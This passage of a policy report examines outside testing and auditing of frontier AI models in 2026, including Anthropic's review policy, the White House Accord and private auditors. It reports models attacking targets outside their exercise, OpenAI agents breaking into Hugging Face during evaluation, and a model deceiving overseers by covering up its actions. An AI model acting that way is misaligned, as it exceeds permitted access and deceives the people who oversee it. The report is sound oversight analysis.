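4. Any external reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

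Reviewers therefore see the report after the executives have made their decision. Risk Reports also don't follow the release schedule, so a model may have been on sale for months before a reviewer reads about it. The reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, which is different from testing the model.

Anthropic must arrange a review only when the trust asks for one, a power it gained in April 2026, or when a report on a highly capable model leaves out so much that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. In other cases, the company says it will "work toward" the practice.

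Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and its survival should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. UK AISI could probably meet these conditions because the British government funds it, but the policy does not name any reviewer.

Nothing in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework commits the company to letting a government test its models. In practice, Anthropic has given models to both institutes since 2024. It launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, but this did not breach the framework.

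For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough, possibly under national regulation. Until then, Anthropic's own executives decide whether to go ahead with its systems. In some cases they also need the approval of the board and the trust, for instance when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous.

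In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promised more detailed outside review but weakened its promise to stop. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may make different promises in their own frameworks, since each company sets its own terms. The Seoul pledge does not require them all to treat government testers the same way.

### Whether government findings changed anything in 2026

Developers' promises would matter less if developers reliably acted on government testers' findings. In several documented cases in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had reported. It is less clear whether developers acted on the findings in the prominent cases of 2026.

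Fable 5 is the best example of a government changing a safeguard, because Anthropic added a classifier before the Commerce Department let the model back on the market. But the technique the classifier blocked came from an Amazon report, and no public evidence shows that a CAISI finding caused the suspension. The limits on GPT-5.6 followed a request from the administration, which also disclosed no test result.

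UK AISI reported before GPT-6 Astra's release that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its exercise, and OpenAI released it anyway. The finding is public, but there is no public account of its effect. OpenAI may have strengthened its monitoring in response, but it is not known to have postponed the launch.

A few weeks later OpenAI ended work on another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Sanger, the model had shown high levels of what the company called deception, including covering up its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Test results can therefore stop a release, but here OpenAI decided, and no government is known to have supplied the evidence.

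Less publicized examples may exist. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and the developers presumably fixed some of them. Such fixes would count for more than the assurances that OpenAI and Anthropic gave MPs in October, which left each company to judge a government's warning for itself.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down until it had AI agents under control. One of his proposals was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

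Sanger describes the idea as having outside experts take part in development and raise the alarm if they see something going wrong. He traces it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The comparison is helpful but flattering to the AI companies, because the agency draws its inspectors from countries around the world, while Anthropic and OpenAI would invite evaluators under voluntary pledges.

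Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies could help catch what a test shortly before launch cannot, namely what a model did during training or while staff used it internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, months before a government would likely have seen a finished product. An evaluator working on site might notice such behaviour early, provided the company gave them access to the right records and did not control what they could report, and these terms will matter more than the evaluator's location.

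### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

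The companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length:

- Internal controls monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
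- An internal team makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The list of subjects is shorter than in 2023 and leaves out bias and discrimination. But the accord includes alignment, and it treats a model breaking into systems unprompted as a separate problem. Lutnick had not instructed CAISI to test American models for that. In effect, the administration has asked companies and their auditors to watch for misconduct by models, while its own testers concentrate on national security.

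The auditor's job is narrower than a government tester's. A monitor can work as intended and still miss an attack its designers didn't anticipate. In 2025 the two institutes found such attacks by trying to break Anthropic's classifiers, and an auditor who only confirmed that the classifiers were running would have missed them. This wording allows an auditor to run its own attacks, but it also allows a company to hire one that mainly reviews documents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

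The quoted text of the accord requires an auditor or evaluator, but it does not require this person to work inside the company or be free to speak publicly. Sanger writes that the companies committed in the accord to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, which goes further than the quoted text. The accord is therefore separate from the embedded-evaluator pledges, and Google, Meta and xAI did not accept embedding by signing it.

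The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order. In June the president set up government scrutiny of models before release, and in September he "apparently went in the other direction" by endorsing self-policing. Government testing and self-policing can operate together, since the NSA can examine a model's hacking ability while an auditor checks the developer's controls. But a company that has paid for an audit can more easily argue that further government testing is unnecessary.

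The main promises, side by side, show how little the conditions on release have to do with outside results.

| Promise | Words on outside scrutiny | Condition on release |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming" | None stated |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The company must be able to reduce the risks sufficiently |
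| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | "input from external experts" | Anthropic must have the safeguards its own thresholds require |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | "external review" of Risk Reports, required in limited cases | Executives must approve, sometimes with the board and trust |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | "independent external auditor or evaluator" | None stated |

### The deadlines set in December

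Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters gives the dates the White House announced.

| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Companies "agreed" |
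| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Companies "will aim" |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor could start work without knowing which standards to check against. The companies also have no deadline for completing or publishing an audit, so even if every company meets its existing deadlines, the public may know by February who the auditors are but not what they found.

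On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which Crowell & Moring says is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That period ends on 1 February, the day after the last deadline, so the report will give the administration a chance to comment.

### What state laws add

GovAI describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. As a result, a company may have a legal duty to publish and follow a framework whose main terms it wrote itself.

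California's law, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. This makes it harder to hide a lack of outside testing, as critics accused Google of doing with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the law does not require developers to give models to government testers or hire independent auditors, and a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that outsiders had little involvement.

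### Private auditors instead of government testers

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, welcomed the accord because companies were accepting responsibility and submitting to external audits. He wrote on social media that this was "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, disagreed. He said the Biden administration had recognised that voluntary pledges would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, Sanger reported. Sacks may be right about treaties, but the administration could instead have given more money to the US government center that already tested models, or let it publish.

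A better argument for private auditors is that government testers answer to politicians. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing in June, which it could not do as easily to a private firm. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies less independent, which will make it harder for them to provide neutral technical oversight.

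Private evaluators can also offer more staff and more specialised skills than the US center, which is small and has many other jobs. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular already examine models' behaviour or hacking ability, and some of their findings have been less favourable to developers than the developers' own test results. An American auditor might also have kept its access in September, when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States.

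Companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that delays a valuable launch may not get another contract. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to address this conflict of interest. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. One of their models is financial auditing, in which accredited firms check public companies' accounts under an independent board with government oversight. The plan's weakness is that participation is optional, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or insurers insist on an accredited audit.

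Private auditors also lack the security agencies' classified knowledge of weapons and real attacks. An auditor can check whether a model refuses questions about pathogens but may not know which answers would help a weapons programme. The government's advantage is smaller in testing conduct, because secret intelligence is little help in judging whether a model will deceive its operators. Private testers need time and good access for that work and do not always get them. Apollo, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

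A government learns the results of a private audit only if the company or the auditor shares them. Anthropic, for example, refused to give a Commons committee the full version of METR's report on AI research at the company. When UK AISI tests a model itself, ministers can learn the results from their own staff.
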